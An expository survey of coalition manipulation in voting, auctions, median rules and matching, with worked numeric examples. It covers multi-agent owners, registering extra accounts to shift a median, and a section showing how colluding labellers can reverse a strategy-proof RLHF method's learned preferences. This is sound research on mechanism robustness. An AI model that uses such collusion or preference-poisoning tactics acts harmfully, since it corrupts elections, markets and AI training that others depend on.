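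The members don't need to pay one another, because they all prefer B to A. The agreement is also self-enforcing, because no member gains by going back to voting for C. If the coalition is only just large enough, a single defection makes A win. If it is larger than necessary, a single defection doesn't change the result. The hard part is finding enough C supporters who prefer B to A and predicting the lead to within a few dozen votes.

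The coalition's gain is a loss for A's supporters. But under impartial culture, about as many voters prefer B to A as prefer A to B, so the result isn't much worse for the electorate as a whole. The calculation also assumes that no other voters change their votes in response. Roughly half of C's supporters prefer A to B and could vote for A instead. If all of C's supporters switched to whichever of A and B they preferred, the majority's choice between the two would win, as in a runoff. The coalition therefore does most harm when only one side is organised.

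Under other voting rules, the coalition size needed still grows with the square root of the number of voters, but the exact numbers differ. Pritchard and Wilson's formulas imply that with three candidates the Borda rule requires a coalition about 1.7 times as large as plurality does, or roughly 70 members for an even chance of success. If each voter instead votes against one candidate, small coalitions do about as well as under plurality, but about half of elections are safe from coalitions of any size.

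### The square-root threshold

Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, proves a general version of this result. For n voters and coalitions of up to B members, the chance that some coalition can manipulate is of order

min(B/√n, 1).

"Of order" means that the chance lies between two fixed multiples of this expression once n is large. The result covers plurality, Borda, instant-runoff voting and several other common rules, for any fixed number of candidates above two. It holds under impartial culture and when voters differ in how likely they are to choose each ranking, provided every voter could choose any ranking and the probabilities can average out to an even contest.

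Xia also considers coalitions that want to elect the candidate who came last. With m candidates, their chance of success is of order min(B/√n, 1)^(m − 1), because they have to close several gaps at once. This holds for rules that add up points, except the one in which voters vote against a candidate. With three candidates and B equal to a tenth of √n, the expression is 1%, compared with 10% for ordinary manipulation. Small coalitions are therefore much more likely to elect a close runner-up than the candidate who came last.

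The protection disappears if an adversary can see the votes and then alter a fixed share of them, however small. The chance that a coalition can manipulate no longer shrinks as the electorate grows, even if the coalition has only one member. In the example, altering 1% of the votes means changing 100 ballots. Moving a ballot from the winner to the runner-up cuts the lead by two, so the adversary can erase any lead of up to 200 votes, and the lead is that small in 99.8% of elections. A single voter could then tip the result. This is a worst case, since random errors in 1% of ballots would do very little. An adversary who can alter the ballots at will could also usually choose the winner without a coalition.

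### Any coalition or a particular one

The table above gives the chance that *some* coalition of a given size could have changed the result. A particular group of that size has a much smaller chance. Suppose ten friends all rank C first, B second and A last. They can gain by lying only if A wins and B is a close second, which is one of six possible orders of finish, so their chance is about 2%, compared with 14% for some coalition of ten. Ten voters chosen at random have about the same chance as the friends, because on average fewer than two of them have a ranking that lets them gain by lying, given the order of finish.

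But the square-root threshold applies to particular groups too. Procaccia and Rosenschein proved that, under most rules that add up points, a given coalition almost never changes the result of a large election if its size grows more slowly than √n, and can almost always elect anyone it likes if its size grows faster. Xia and Conitzer extended this to nearly all common voting rules. Both results left open what happens when the coalition has c√n members for some fixed c. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2018) showed that the chance of success then rises smoothly with c, both for a given coalition and for the best-placed coalition of that size.

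The proof also gives a value of c that guarantees success with a chosen probability. For a 90% chance of being able to elect any of three candidates, c is about 386, which would mean 38,600 members in an electorate of 10,000. Plurality actually requires far fewer. If 10,000 other people vote at random, someone who directs about 170 additional ballots can elect any of the three candidates 90% of the time, because the gap between first and last place is usually smaller than that.

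In these results, the members of a given coalition vote as instructed, whatever they prefer. This is a strong assumption about people but a realistic one about agents with a single owner.

### Coalitions of any size and instant-runoff voting

De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026) recount in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* that, if coalitions can be any size, the chance that some coalition can manipulate a plurality election approaches 1 in a large random electorate. The same is true of Borda and most other rules that add up points. They concede that such coalitions may be hard to organise and treat this probability mainly as a measure of how often voters would regret having voted honestly.

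Instant-runoff voting does better. Voters rank the candidates, and each round eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to the next remaining candidate on each, until one candidate is left. De Panafieu and colleagues study what they call a "super Condorcet winner", a candidate c who gets more than an equal share of the first choices in every contest against some or all of the others. With three candidates, c must get more than a third of the first choices overall and beat each rival head to head.

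No coalition can stop such a candidate from winning. Suppose a coalition wants to elect w instead. It has to get c eliminated in some round while w is still in the running. In that round, the voters who rank c above all the other remaining candidates prefer c to w, so they aren't in the coalition. Their votes alone give c more than an equal share, so c can't be in last place.

De Panafieu and colleagues prove that in large random electorates the reverse is almost always true as well: if there is no such candidate, some coalition can manipulate the count. For three candidates, the chance that a super Condorcet winner exists is

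3 × [1/8 + (π/4 + π/4 + arcsin(1/3))/(4π)] ≈ 0.83,

so about 17% of elections are open to manipulation by some coalition. A single runoff between the top two candidates gives the same protection with three candidates but none in the limit with four or more.

Instant-runoff elections also have a computational defence against manipulation, but it is weak. In the worst cases, the computation needed to find a successful lie grows rapidly with the number of candidates. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) simulated millions of instant-runoff elections with up to 128 voters and 128 candidates. In almost all of them, a program could easily find a successful lie for a single voter or show that none existed. The study also found that a coalition of about √n members, all casting the same ballot, could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the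 time. *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (Walsh, 2009) examined three-candidate elections in which people vote against a candidate and some votes weigh more than others. It found that a coalition of B members could elect a chosen candidate with probability close to 1 − (2/3)e^(−B/√n), which is 33% without a coalition and 75% with √n members.

### Votes that aren't independent

All these calculations depend on close contests, which impartial culture makes unusually common. Suppose instead that each of the 10,000 voters supports A with probability 36%, B with 34% and C with 30%. A's expected lead over B is then 200 votes, and the chance that 40 members are enough falls from 50% to under 3%. With a million voters, the expected lead is 20,000 and its standard deviation is still under 1,000, so a successful coalition would need about 2% of the electorate. When one candidate has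 a lead in expected support, the required coalition size grows in proportion to the electorate.

Slinko, in *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances*, reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which voters resemble one another. The model treats every possible division of the electorate among the rankings as equally likely, so lopsided results are common. The chance that k of the n voters can change the result is then at most of order k/n, so a coalition keeps its power as n grows only if it includes a fixed share of the electorate. Slinko also reports an earlier finding that, in this model, coalitions of any size can manipulate only 7/24 (about 29%) of large three-candidate plurality elections, whereas the share approaches 100% under impartial culture.

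Weaker forms of resemblance leave the square root in place. Baharad and Neeman assume that voters' preferences are correlated with those of their "neighbours" but that this correlation fades quickly with distance. Let dᵢ be the effect of voter i's ballot on the gap between two candidates. The variance of the gap per voter is then

σ² = Var(d₁) + 2 × [Cov(d₁, d₂) + Cov(d₁, d₃) + …].

If the covariances have a finite sum, the gap still grows with √n, and the chance that a coalition of fixed size can manipulate still falls in proportion to 1/√n. A finite sum is a reasonable assumption for people influenced by their families or towns. It may fail for agents, because copies of one model can be anywhere in the electorate, and their number can grow as the electorate grows.

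### Blocks of agents

Suppose 100 operators run 100 agents each, and each operator's agents all vote the same way. The 10,000 ballots then reflect only 100 separate decisions. Each ballot has 99 copies, so the formula above gives a variance of 100 × 2/3 per ballot, and the gap between two candidates has a standard deviation of 816 votes instead of 82. But an operator who switches moves 100 ballots at once. Measured in blocks of 100 ballots, the standard deviation is 8.2, the same as in an election with 100 individual voters.

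The table gives approximate results for 10,000 ballots when the blocks are all the same size and choose their rankings at random:

| Ballots per block | Separate decision-makers | Standard deviation of the gap, in ballots | Chance that one decision-maker can manipulate | Decision-makers needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 82 | 1.5% | 40 |
| 25 | 400 | 408 | 7% | 8 |
| 100 | 100 | 816 | 14% | 4 |
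| 400 | 25 | 1,633 | 27% | 2 |

Larger blocks mean that a coalition needs more ballots but fewer agreements. With 25 operators, a coalition needs 800 ballots instead of 40 for an even chance of success, but only two operators have to agree. An organiser who counted 10,000 ballots and relied on the square root of that number would greatly overestimate how hard the election was to manipulate.

Agents that merely tend to vote alike would make small coalitions less powerful by widening the gap. If every two votes had a correlation of just 0.01, the gap would be about as wide as with blocks of 100, but nobody would gain control over the votes. Agents become a coalition when they also *change* their votes together, either because one owner directs them or because copies of a model respond in the same way to the same opinion poll. Experiments are needed to measure how alike such copies are.

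Real blocks needn't be equal in size, as they are in the table. Suppose one owner with 100 agents joins 10,000 independent voters, and the owner ranks C first, B second and A last. If all the agents honestly vote for C, then C wins about 82% of the time instead of 33%, and A and B each win about 9% of the time. When A would otherwise win, the owner can sometimes make B win by having the agents vote for B, which shifts about 5 of A's 9 percentage points to B. Most of the owner's influence comes from having 100 votes, and lying adds only a little. A voting rule that made every voter honest would therefore leave most of this influence intact, and to reduce it the organiser would have to limit how many votes each owner can cast.

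Even the number of decision-makers can be misleading when one block is very large. If one owner casts 2,000 of the 10,000 ballots and everyone else votes independently, there are 8,001 decision-makers. But the gap between two candidates among the independent voters has a standard deviation of only 73 votes, so the owner's favourite wins practically every time.

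## A large market in which no single buyer moves the price

In a large market, one buyer's bid seldom has much effect on the price. Economists have long argued that a market with enough participants can therefore do without a strategy-proof mechanism. This argument works well for buyers acting alone, but whether it works for buyers acting as a group depends on whether the group grows along with the market.

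### Strategy-proofness in the large

Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, turn the argument into a test that a mechanism can pass or fail. Suppose participant i reports rᵢ in a market of n participants, and the other n − 1 reports are independent draws from some distribution m. Let φⁿ(rᵢ, m) be the lottery over outcomes that i then faces. The mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if, for every ε > 0 and every m that gives each possible report some chance,

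uᵢ[φⁿ(tᵢ, m)] ≥ uᵢ[φⁿ(rᵢ, m)] − ε

for all tᵢ and rᵢ once n is large enough.

This relaxes strategy-proofness in two ways. Honesty has to be only approximately optimal, and only in a large market. It also has to be optimal only against a distribution of the others' reports, rather than every list of reports they might send. A participant may have a good idea of what the others want overall, but doesn't know exactly what they will report.

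The uniform-price auction, in which all winners pay the same market-clearing price, needs both relaxations. Suppose the seller has two units per bidder, and every other bidder asks for two units at $100. A bidder who knows this can ask for one unit instead of two. Demand is then one unit short of supply, and the price drops from $100 to zero, however many bidders there are. So the auction isn't even approximately strategy-proof for someone who knows all the other reports. But this works only when demand almost exactly matches supply. If the other reports are random, the chance that one bidder can lower the price this way goes to zero as the market grows, and the auction passes the test.

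A single bidder can manipulate a pay-as-bid auction, in which each winner pays its own bid, whether there are a hundred bidders or a million. If a bidder values a unit at $500 and expects bids above $100 to win, it does better by bidding $101, which saves it $399 compared with bidding its true value. It needs only a rough idea of the clearing price, which bidders often have.

Mechanisms without money can fail in the same way. The *Supplementary Appendix to "Strategy-proofness in the Large"* (2017) gives an example with the Boston mechanism, which fills school places by first choices before second choices. Schools A and B each have room for a sixth of the students, and two thirds of the students put A first. A student who puts A first gets in with probability 1/4, and one who puts B first gets in with probability 1/2. Anyone who prefers A but likes B more than half as much does better by claiming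 to prefer B. Deferred acceptance, a procedure for matching applicants with schools or employers, passes the test although it isn't fully strategy-proof.

Azevedo and Budish find that the test's results largely match how people behave in practice. For each mechanism they classify as failing, researchers have documented strategic misreporting. Studies of uniform-price auctions of government debt have found negligible underbidding with as few as 13 bidders. The Wharton School, which allocates courses through a mechanism that passes, tells students in its training manual not to think strategically, because "you are only one of 1600 students".

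### Why the guarantee covers one participant

The criterion covers only one participant lying at a time, and Azevedo and Budish do not extend it to coalitions. They mention collusion only when reporting Milton Friedman's argument that pay-as-bid auctions scare off inexperienced bidders, which makes it easier for dealers to collude.

Their main theorem suggests what would go wrong. It says that a mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if it is envy-free, meaning that no participant would rather have what another participant receives. The proof splits the gain from copying someone else's report into two parts:

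- the gain from getting that person's outcome while the overall distribution of reports stays the same, which can't be positive if nobody envies anybody
- the gain from changing the overall distribution, which shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n.

A coalition of a tenth of the participants can change the distribution by a tenth at any market size, so the second part need not shrink.

The test is also of little use for evaluating voting rules. Every voting rule that treats voters alike passes, because everyone gets the same outcome and one ballot has almost no effect on it. Azevedo and Budish point this out and propose a stricter version of the test that excludes such cases.

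### One thousand buyers

Suppose a seller has 900 identical units, and 1,000 buyers each want one. The buyers value a unit at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000. The 900 highest bidders win, and each pays the highest losing bid. If everyone bids honestly, the buyers with values from 101 to 1,000 win and pay 100 each.

This is the VCG auction for buyers who each want one item, so no single buyer gains by lying, whatever the size of the market. This is a stronger property than the large-market criterion requires.

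Now suppose the 100 winners with the lowest values, from 101 to 200, form a coalition. If k of them stay out, starting with the lowest, the next k buyers below 100 take their units and the price falls by k. The coalition's total gain is

k(100 − k) − k(k + 1)/2.

The first term is the saving of the members who still buy, and the second is the profit that the withdrawn members give up. The gain is largest when k is 33, and the price then falls to 67. The effects are as follows:

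| Group | Change compared with honest bidding |
|---|---|
| 67 members who still buy | +2,211 |
| 33 members who withdraw | −561 |
| 800 winners outside the coalition | +26,400 |
| 33 outsiders who now win a unit | +561 |
| Seller | −29,700 |

The coalition gains 1,650 in total. If each member who still buys gives 16.5 of its saving of 33 to the members who withdrew, the withdrawn members recover their lost profit and every member ends up 16.5 better off. The seller loses 18 times as much as the coalition gains, and nearly all of the difference goes to buyers outside the coalition. The remaining 1,089 is lost because 33 units go to people who value them less.

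### Would the members keep to it?

Members who stay out here would have won under honest bidding, so they have a reason to cheat that is mostly absent from a two-bidder ring at a single-item auction, where the one who stays out would have lost anyway. A member with value v would have made v − 100 under honest bidding, and with an equal split it ends up with v − 83.5 for staying out. If it secretly bids its value instead, it wins a unit at a price of 68 and makes v − 68, which is 15.5 more, even if the coalition then pays it nothing.

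The coalition can remove this temptation by paying each withdrawn member v − 68 if it stays out. These payments total 1,617 and leave 594 for the 67 members who buy, or about 9 each. The withdrawn members still have to trust the buyers to pay them after the sale.

A better plan is for 50 winners to recruit the 50 highest losers, whose values run from 51 to 100, and have those losers stay out of the market. The price then falls to 50. The winners save 2,500 in total, or 25 for each of the 100 members, and nobody gives up a unit. As in the single-item ring, the winners have to pay the losers, but the losers can't profit by cheating.

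Recruiting is harder than either calculation suggests, because a buyer gains more by staying outside the coalition than by joining it. Suppose the buyer at 200 refuses to join the original coalition. The other 99 members still do best by withdrawing 33 of themselves, so the buyer at 200 pays 67 and keeps the whole saving of 33, twice what it would have had as a member. If members split the gains equally and could leave freely, the coalition would shrink in this way until it had only three members, each gaining a third of a unit of money. D'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, find the same pattern among sellers. Firms outside a cartel get a disproportionate share of the benefit, although some cartel is always stable when there is a finite number of identical firms.

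Repeating the sale would normally help a cartel, because members who notice a cheat can punish it in the next sale. But cheating is harder to notice in a large market. One cheat in the example raises the price from 67 to 68, while in a market a thousand times larger the same act would raise it by 0.001. Edward Green's *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* shows that this kind of collusion breaks down in markets with many participants unless extraordinarily precise information is available. An auctioneer who publishes every bid with the bidder's name supplies that information.

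A single owner with 100 agents avoids these difficulties and keeps the whole 1,650 by instructing 33 agents not to bid. Ausubel and Cramton (1998) describe the same tactic among large bidders in spectrum and Treasury auctions, who ask for fewer units to pay less for the ones they win. The large-market criterion doesn't rule this out. In Azevedo and Budish's auction model, the number of units any one bidder can want stays fixed as the market grows, so the model doesn't cover a bidder who wants a tenth of the supply however large the market is.

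Ausubel and Cramton show that VCG avoids the problem if a large bidder bids openly for all the units it wants, as the owner of two agents did in the earlier two-item auction. The owner of 100 agents would then pay 5,050, compared with 10,000 if the agents bid separately and honestly, and would have no reason to withhold.

### What happens as the market grows

The same calculation works for a market of any size. Let N buyers have values spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, and let the seller have enough units for 90% of them, so that the honest price stays at about 100. Neighbouring values are now 1,000/N apart. If the c winners with the lowest values form a coalition and withdraw k members, the price falls by 1,000k/N and the coalition gains approximately

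(1,000/N) × [k(c − k) − k²/2].

This is largest when k = c/3, so a third of the members should withdraw. The total gain is then (1,000/N) × c²/6, and the gain per member is

(1,000/6) × (c/N).

The gain per member therefore depends on the coalition's share of the market, c/N, and not on its size. (This holds up to a share of 30%, at which point the price reaches zero.)

| Buyers | Gain per member, coalition of 100 | Gain per member, coalition of 10% |
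|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.65 | 16.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0165 | 16.7 |

The 1,000 in the formula reflects how thinly the values are spread. If twice as many buyers had values close to the clearing price, each withdrawal would move the price half as far and the gain would halve. A seller can limit the damage with a reserve price. With a reserve of 90, the coalition could push the price down by at most 10.

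Random variation in the buyers' values does not protect the seller either. If the values were random draws, the honest price would have a standard deviation of about 9.5 with 1,000 buyers and 0.3 with a million. A single buyer's effect on the price shrinks much faster, from 1 to 0.001, so it becomes negligible relative to the random variation. But a coalition of 10% of the buyers lowers the price by 33 in both markets. If anything, a larger market makes the coalition's plan easier, because the coalition can predict the honest price more accurately.

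In a large election, coalitions gain power when their size reaches the square root of the population, √N. In this market, a coalition of √N buyers gains about 167 in total, however large the market is. As the market grows, each member's share soon becomes too small to be worth the effort. With a million buyers, for example, the coalition's 1,000 members get 0.17 each. But an owner who can add agents at almost no cost cares about the total gain, not the gain per agent. Market growth therefore protects against such an owner only if the owner's number of real buying agents grows more slowly than √N.

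### A coalition drawn at random

The coalitions in the table consist of the buyers who can move the price most cheaply. An operator whose customers resemble the general population can't select buyers that way. Every tenth buyer in the original market, with values of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 1,000, can stand in for a random 10%. Of these 100 buyers, 10 lose and 90 win.

The coalition's best plan is for its losers and its nine lowest winners to stay out. The price falls from 100 to 89, so the remaining 81 members save 11 each, or 891 in total. The nine withdrawn winners give up 10, 20 and so on up to 90, or 450 in total. The coalition gains 441, which is 4.4 per member instead of 16.5. Its members are spread out, so after the first few withdrawals, any others have to come from buyers who value their units well above the price.

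In a large market, a random coalition with a small share c/N of the buyers gains roughly 400 × (c/N)² per member. Halving the share cuts this gain to a quarter, whereas it would only halve the gain for a coalition of the lowest-value winners. Random coalitions are therefore much weaker when they are small. Their gain still depends on their share of the buyers rather than on the size of the market, so a random 10% gains about 4 per member whether there are a thousand buyers or a million.

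### Older results on large economies

The case for trusting large markets goes back to *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies* (Postlewaite and Roberts, 1976), which studies consumers who trade goods at prices that balance supply and demand. A consumer can usually gain something by misstating its demand, but this gain goes to zero as the number of consumers grows. The result holds if the economy grows by adding exact copies of the existing consumers, or if it approaches a limit at which equilibrium prices respond continuously, so that a tiny change in who takes part can't make them jump. The auction in which one bidder brought the price from $100 to zero shows why such a condition is needed. Like the newer criterion, the theorem concerns what any one consumer can achieve.

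Hammond (1987), in *Markets as Constraints*, considers a continuum of agents, as numerous as the points on a line. Any finite group of them can lie to the mechanism and then secretly trade goods among themselves. No such group can gain if everyone faces the same fixed price per unit for each tradeable good and agents the mechanism can't tell apart have the same budget options. Under some further assumptions, only allocations that meet these conditions resist such groups.

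They resist because a group cannot afford holdings that make every member better off. Whatever a member prefers to its honest purchase must cost more than its budget, or it would have bought that instead. So if lying and swapping goods left every member better off, their final holdings would together cost more than their combined budgets. That is impossible, because swapping only moves goods around inside the group, and each member's official purchases stayed within a budget that lying could not enlarge. The argument would fail if prices differed between people, because they could then profit from arbitrage, as Hagen's suppliers could.

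The argument takes prices as given, so it applies only to groups too small to move them. Hammond (1998), in *Multilaterally Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Random Aumann–Hildenbrand Macroeconomies*, explains that a finite group has measure zero in a continuum, just as a hundred points, or a million, take up none of the length of a line. Such a group can't move prices. The coalition of 100 in the table, whose gain fades as N grows, corresponds to this finite group. A coalition of 10% corresponds to a tenth of the line, and the theorem doesn't cover it. All 1,000 buyers in the example face the same price, as Hammond requires, but the coalition makes its whole profit by changing that price.

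Robert Aumann's earlier work on continuum economies did allow coalitions with a positive share, and found that even they can't do better than a competitive market by leaving it and trading only with one another. But the 100 buyers profit by staying in the market and bidding less. They own no units to trade, so leaving would get them nothing.

Results for a continuum of traders do not fully carry over to finite markets, even when traders act alone. In *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange*, Córdoba and Hammond (1998) cite a theorem by Barberà and Jackson that strategy-proof exchange rules meeting some standard conditions can trade goods only in a few fixed proportions. Such rules stay inefficient however large the economy becomes. Córdoba and Hammond's alternative splits the traders into two halves, sets each half's prices from the other half's reports, and leaves one extra agent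 to absorb any imbalance. Under their assumptions, the chance that a lone trader can manipulate it goes to zero as the economy grows. A coalition with members in both halves could still collude, because its members in each half could influence the prices faced by those in the other.

Adding agents to a market therefore protects it from a colluding group that stays the same size, but not from one that keeps the same share of the agents. If a market grows from 1,000 agents to a million because 999,000 new owners join, the original 100 colluders will find it very hard to exploit. If it grows by the same amount because ten operators each run 100,000 agents instead of 100, each operator still controls a tenth of the agents and can lower the price by as much as before.

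## Median votes and trading cycles, two rules that resist coalitions

A coalition with a tenth of the buyers can lower a market price however many buyers there are. Two rules that use no money resist coalitions much better. One sets a number, such as a budget, at the median of everyone's reports. The other assigns goods, such as houses or time slots on a machine, by having participants trade claims in cycles. Posted prices resist coalitions by ignoring bids, and clock auctions guarantee only that some member of a coalition fails to gain. The median and trading cycles respond to reports but are still strongly group strategy-proof, so even a very large coalition needs side payments or a common owner to gain by lying.

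### The median of single-peaked reports

Suppose the members of a council must choose a budget between 0 and 100, and their preferences are single-peaked, as in the earlier example of tax rates. This means that a member whose favourite budget, or peak, is p prefers x to y whenever p ≤ x < y or y < x ≤ p. The definition doesn't restrict how a member ranks budgets on opposite sides of the peak, so a member may mind overspending more than underspending.

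Each member reports a peak, and the council adopts the median report. If the peaks are 20, 40 and 90, the budget is 40. The average would be 50, and the member at 40 could bring it down to 40 by reporting 10. Nobody can do this to the median, alone or in a group:

1. Let m be the median of the honest reports of an odd number of members, and suppose a coalition's lies raise the budget above m.
2. Anyone with a peak at or below m is then strictly worse off, because the budget has moved further from that peak. If no member of the coalition loses, all of them have peaks above m.
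3. More than half the council has peaks at or below m. All of these people are outside the coalition and still report honestly, so the median can't rise above m.

The same argument works in the other direction. It also rules out coalitions that rely on helpers who lose nothing, so the median meets the strong definition.

The council can add fixed ballots. For instance, two fixed ballots at 0 would change the result above from 40 to 20. The proof still works because fixed ballots never move. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, recall Hervé Moulin's 1980 theorem that, with single-peaked preferences, any strategy-proof rule that treats n voters alike, uses only their favourites and can produce every level is the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed ballots.

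### Buying the median report

Side payments remove this protection. Suppose the members at 20 and 40 each lose 1 for every unit between the budget and their peak, while the member at 90 loses 3. If the member at 40 reports 90 instead, the budget rises from 40 to 90. The member at 90 gains 150 and the member at 40 loses 50, so both are better off if the member at 90 pays the other any amount between 50 and 150. The member at 20 also loses 50 and cannot prevent it by changing its own report.

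This deal raises total value by 50, which is possible because the median doesn't depend on how strongly members feel. But if the third member lost only 1.5 per unit, it would gain 75, which is still enough to pay the second member, and total value would fall by 25.

The second member would like to take the money and report 40 anyway. The third can prevent this by paying only after the budget is set at 90, but then the second has to trust the third to pay, as the losers in a bidding ring have to trust the winner.

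In a larger vote, moving the median a short way can still be cheap. Suppose 1,001 voters have peaks at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 100, and each loses 1 for every unit between the result and their peak. To raise the result from 50 to 51, ten voters have to switch, and the cheapest to compensate are those with peaks from 50 to 50.9. Five of them lose from the change, by 3 in total, while the 491 voters with peaks of 51 or more gain 1 each. With about a million voters spread over the same range, the move takes 10,000 switches and about 2,500 in compensation. A larger electorate therefore protects the vote from a lone buyer with a fixed budget, but not from a group whose gains grow with the electorate.

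All ten have to comply, because any one of them who votes honestly moves the result back to its own peak. With an eleventh recruit, no single defection changes the result, so a voter who expects the others to comply loses nothing by complying too and might do so in return for very little.

An owner who can register extra accounts doesn't need to pay anyone. Twenty new accounts that all report 100 also move the median from 50 to 51. If the owner's true peak is 100, all of these reports are truthful.

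### Two decisions at once

Now suppose the council sets two budgets and takes the median of each separately. Three members have peaks at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, −1), measured as changes from the current budgets, and each wants the result to be as close as possible in a straight line. Honest reports give (0, 0). The first two members can do better by both reporting (0.5, 0.5):

| Reports | Result | Distance for member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
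|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Members 1 and 2 report (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| Only member 2 reports (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.80 |

The rule is still strategy-proof for each member alone, but it is no longer even weakly group strategy-proof. The last row shows that the pact is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in the club election. Member 1 does best by reporting honestly while member 2 keeps to the pact, so the pact needs enforcement or a common owner.

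The result also depends on how members measure distance. If they add up their gaps on the two budgets, members 1 and 2 are no better off at (0.5, 0.5) than at (0, 0). With a third budget, a coalition can gain even with this measure. For example, suppose five members have peaks at (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and twice at (−1, −1, −1), so the medians are (0, 0, 0). If the first three all report (1, 1, 1), the medians become (1, 1, 1), and the total gap for each of the three falls from 2 to 1.

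### When protection against one liar extends to groups

Salvador Barberà, Dolors Berga and Bernardo Moreno looked for the feature of preferences that separates one budget from several. The condition in *Individual versus group strategy-proofness* is called sequential inclusion. Suppose honest reports lead to z, and two people both prefer y. The condition requires that we can label them 1 and 2 so that person 2 likes y better than anything that person 1 considers no better than z. If it holds, no strategy-proof rule lets the pair move the outcome from z to y:

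1. Person 1 lies first, and the outcome becomes x. By strategy-proofness, person 1 considers x no better than z.
2. By the condition, person 2 likes y better than x.
3. Person 2 now lies as well, and the outcome becomes y. Person 2 has gained from a lie while everyone else's reports stayed fixed, which strategy-proofness forbids.

For larger groups, these comparisons must also not run in a circle.

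The club election fails the condition. Voters 1 and 2 wanted to elect only B instead of all three candidates. When voter 1 lies by dropping A, B and C win, which is worse for voter 1 but even better for voter 2 than B alone. Voter 2's lie then leaves only B elected, which makes voter 2 worse off, so the contradiction in step 3 does not arise.

The condition holds when preferences are single-peaked or single-dipped. With single-dipped preferences, each person has a least favourite point and likes outcomes more the further they are from it, as residents might when a city decides where to put a waste plant. *Individual versus group strategy proofedness*, a working-paper version by Moreno, Berga and Barberà, adds that similar results hold when a rule only has to resist small groups. If the condition holds for some outcomes but not others, a designer can use it to decide which outcomes to leave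 out.

### Medians in AI training

Developers often train language models by having people compare pairs of answers and steering the model towards the answers they prefer. A person who wants to influence the model may report false preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a single strategic labeller can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategy-proof method with k labellers may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare.

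Their own method estimates from each labeller's comparisons how much weight that person puts on each feature of an answer. It then takes the median weight for each feature and trains the model to score well under those median weights, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. They assume that training can adjust each feature independently. With d features and n comparisons per labeller, one labeller can then gain at most on the order of √(d/n) by lying, and this bound shrinks to zero as n grows.

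This guarantee assumes that the other labellers' data stay fixed, and it doesn't extend to coalitions. Suppose the model can set each of two features anywhere between −1 and +1, and has enough data to learn everyone's reported weights exactly. It then sets each feature to +1 or −1, matching the sign of that feature's median weight.

| Reports | Model's features | Labeller 1, weights (3, −1) | Labeller 2, weights (−1, 3) | Labeller 3, weights (−1, −1) |
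|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | (−1, −1) | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Labellers 1 and 2 report (1, 1) | (+1, +1) | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Only labeller 2 reports (1, 1) | (+1, −1) | +4 | −4 | 0 |

Two labellers can therefore reverse the model's behaviour on both features, and more data won't help, because the method has already learned their false weights perfectly. In this example, their pact raises total welfare from −2 to +2. If each 3 were 1.5, the pair would still gain, but total welfare would fall from +1 to −1. The last row shows that each labeller would do better by cheating on the other, so the pact is easiest to keep when both accounts have the same owner.

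*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes other strategy-proof methods, and it too defines strategy-proofness for one person at a time. One method takes a separate vote on each question the model will face. If each feature in the table stands for one question, a majority vote gives the same result as the medians, and the same pair can manipulate it. Another method picks one person at random to decide everything. Labeller 1 gets +4 if chosen and −4 if labeller 2 is chosen, so a coin toss between them is worth 0 to each on average. If both claim to want (+1, +1), each gets +2 for certain.

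A median can also fail when labellers act alone, if their preferences aren't single-peaked. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) considers labellers who want the system to select their own feedback, whatever its value. In equilibrium they all report the same arbitrary number, which may be nobody's real opinion.

### Deferred acceptance and a costless withdrawal

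Schools, hospitals and housing offices assign places without charging for them. Suppose there are two places, a and b, and three agents, i, j and k. Agent i prefers b to a, k prefers a to b, and j wants only a. Each place has a priority list. Place a ranks i first, then j, then k, and place b ranks k first, then i.

A common procedure is deferred acceptance, due to David Gale and Lloyd Shapley. Each agent applies to its favourite place. Each place provisionally keeps the applicant highest on its list and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. Here it runs as follows:

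1. Agent i applies to b, while j and k apply to a. Place a keeps j and rejects k.
2. Agent k applies to b, which prefers k and rejects i.
3. Agent i applies to a, which prefers i and rejects j.
4. Agent j has nowhere else to apply, so the procedure ends.

Agents i and k each get their second choice, and j gets nothing. The result is stable, meaning that no agent prefers a place where it has higher priority than the current occupant.

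Now suppose j doesn't apply. Agents i and k apply to b and a without competition, so both get their first choice, and j gets nothing, as before. Agent j's failed application had set off the chain of rejections that moved i and k to their second choices. By withdrawing, j can help both of them without making itself worse off, so deferred acceptance is not strongly group strategy-proof. Agent j could also sell its withdrawal, and the deal would be easy to keep because j gains nothing by breaking it.

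Deferred acceptance does have the weaker protection. Dubins and Freedman proved in 1981 that no coalition of applicants can lie in a way that makes every member strictly better off. *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability* (Mandal, 2023) extends this to markets where employers also report preferences and each fills one job. In these markets, any coalition whose members all gain must consist entirely of employers, and its lie leaves every employer at least as well off and no applicant better off. Mandal also shows that, if at least one side's preferences are varied enough, a stable rule that is strategy-proof for everyone is also weakly group strategy-proof. This second result doesn't carry over to employers who hire several people.

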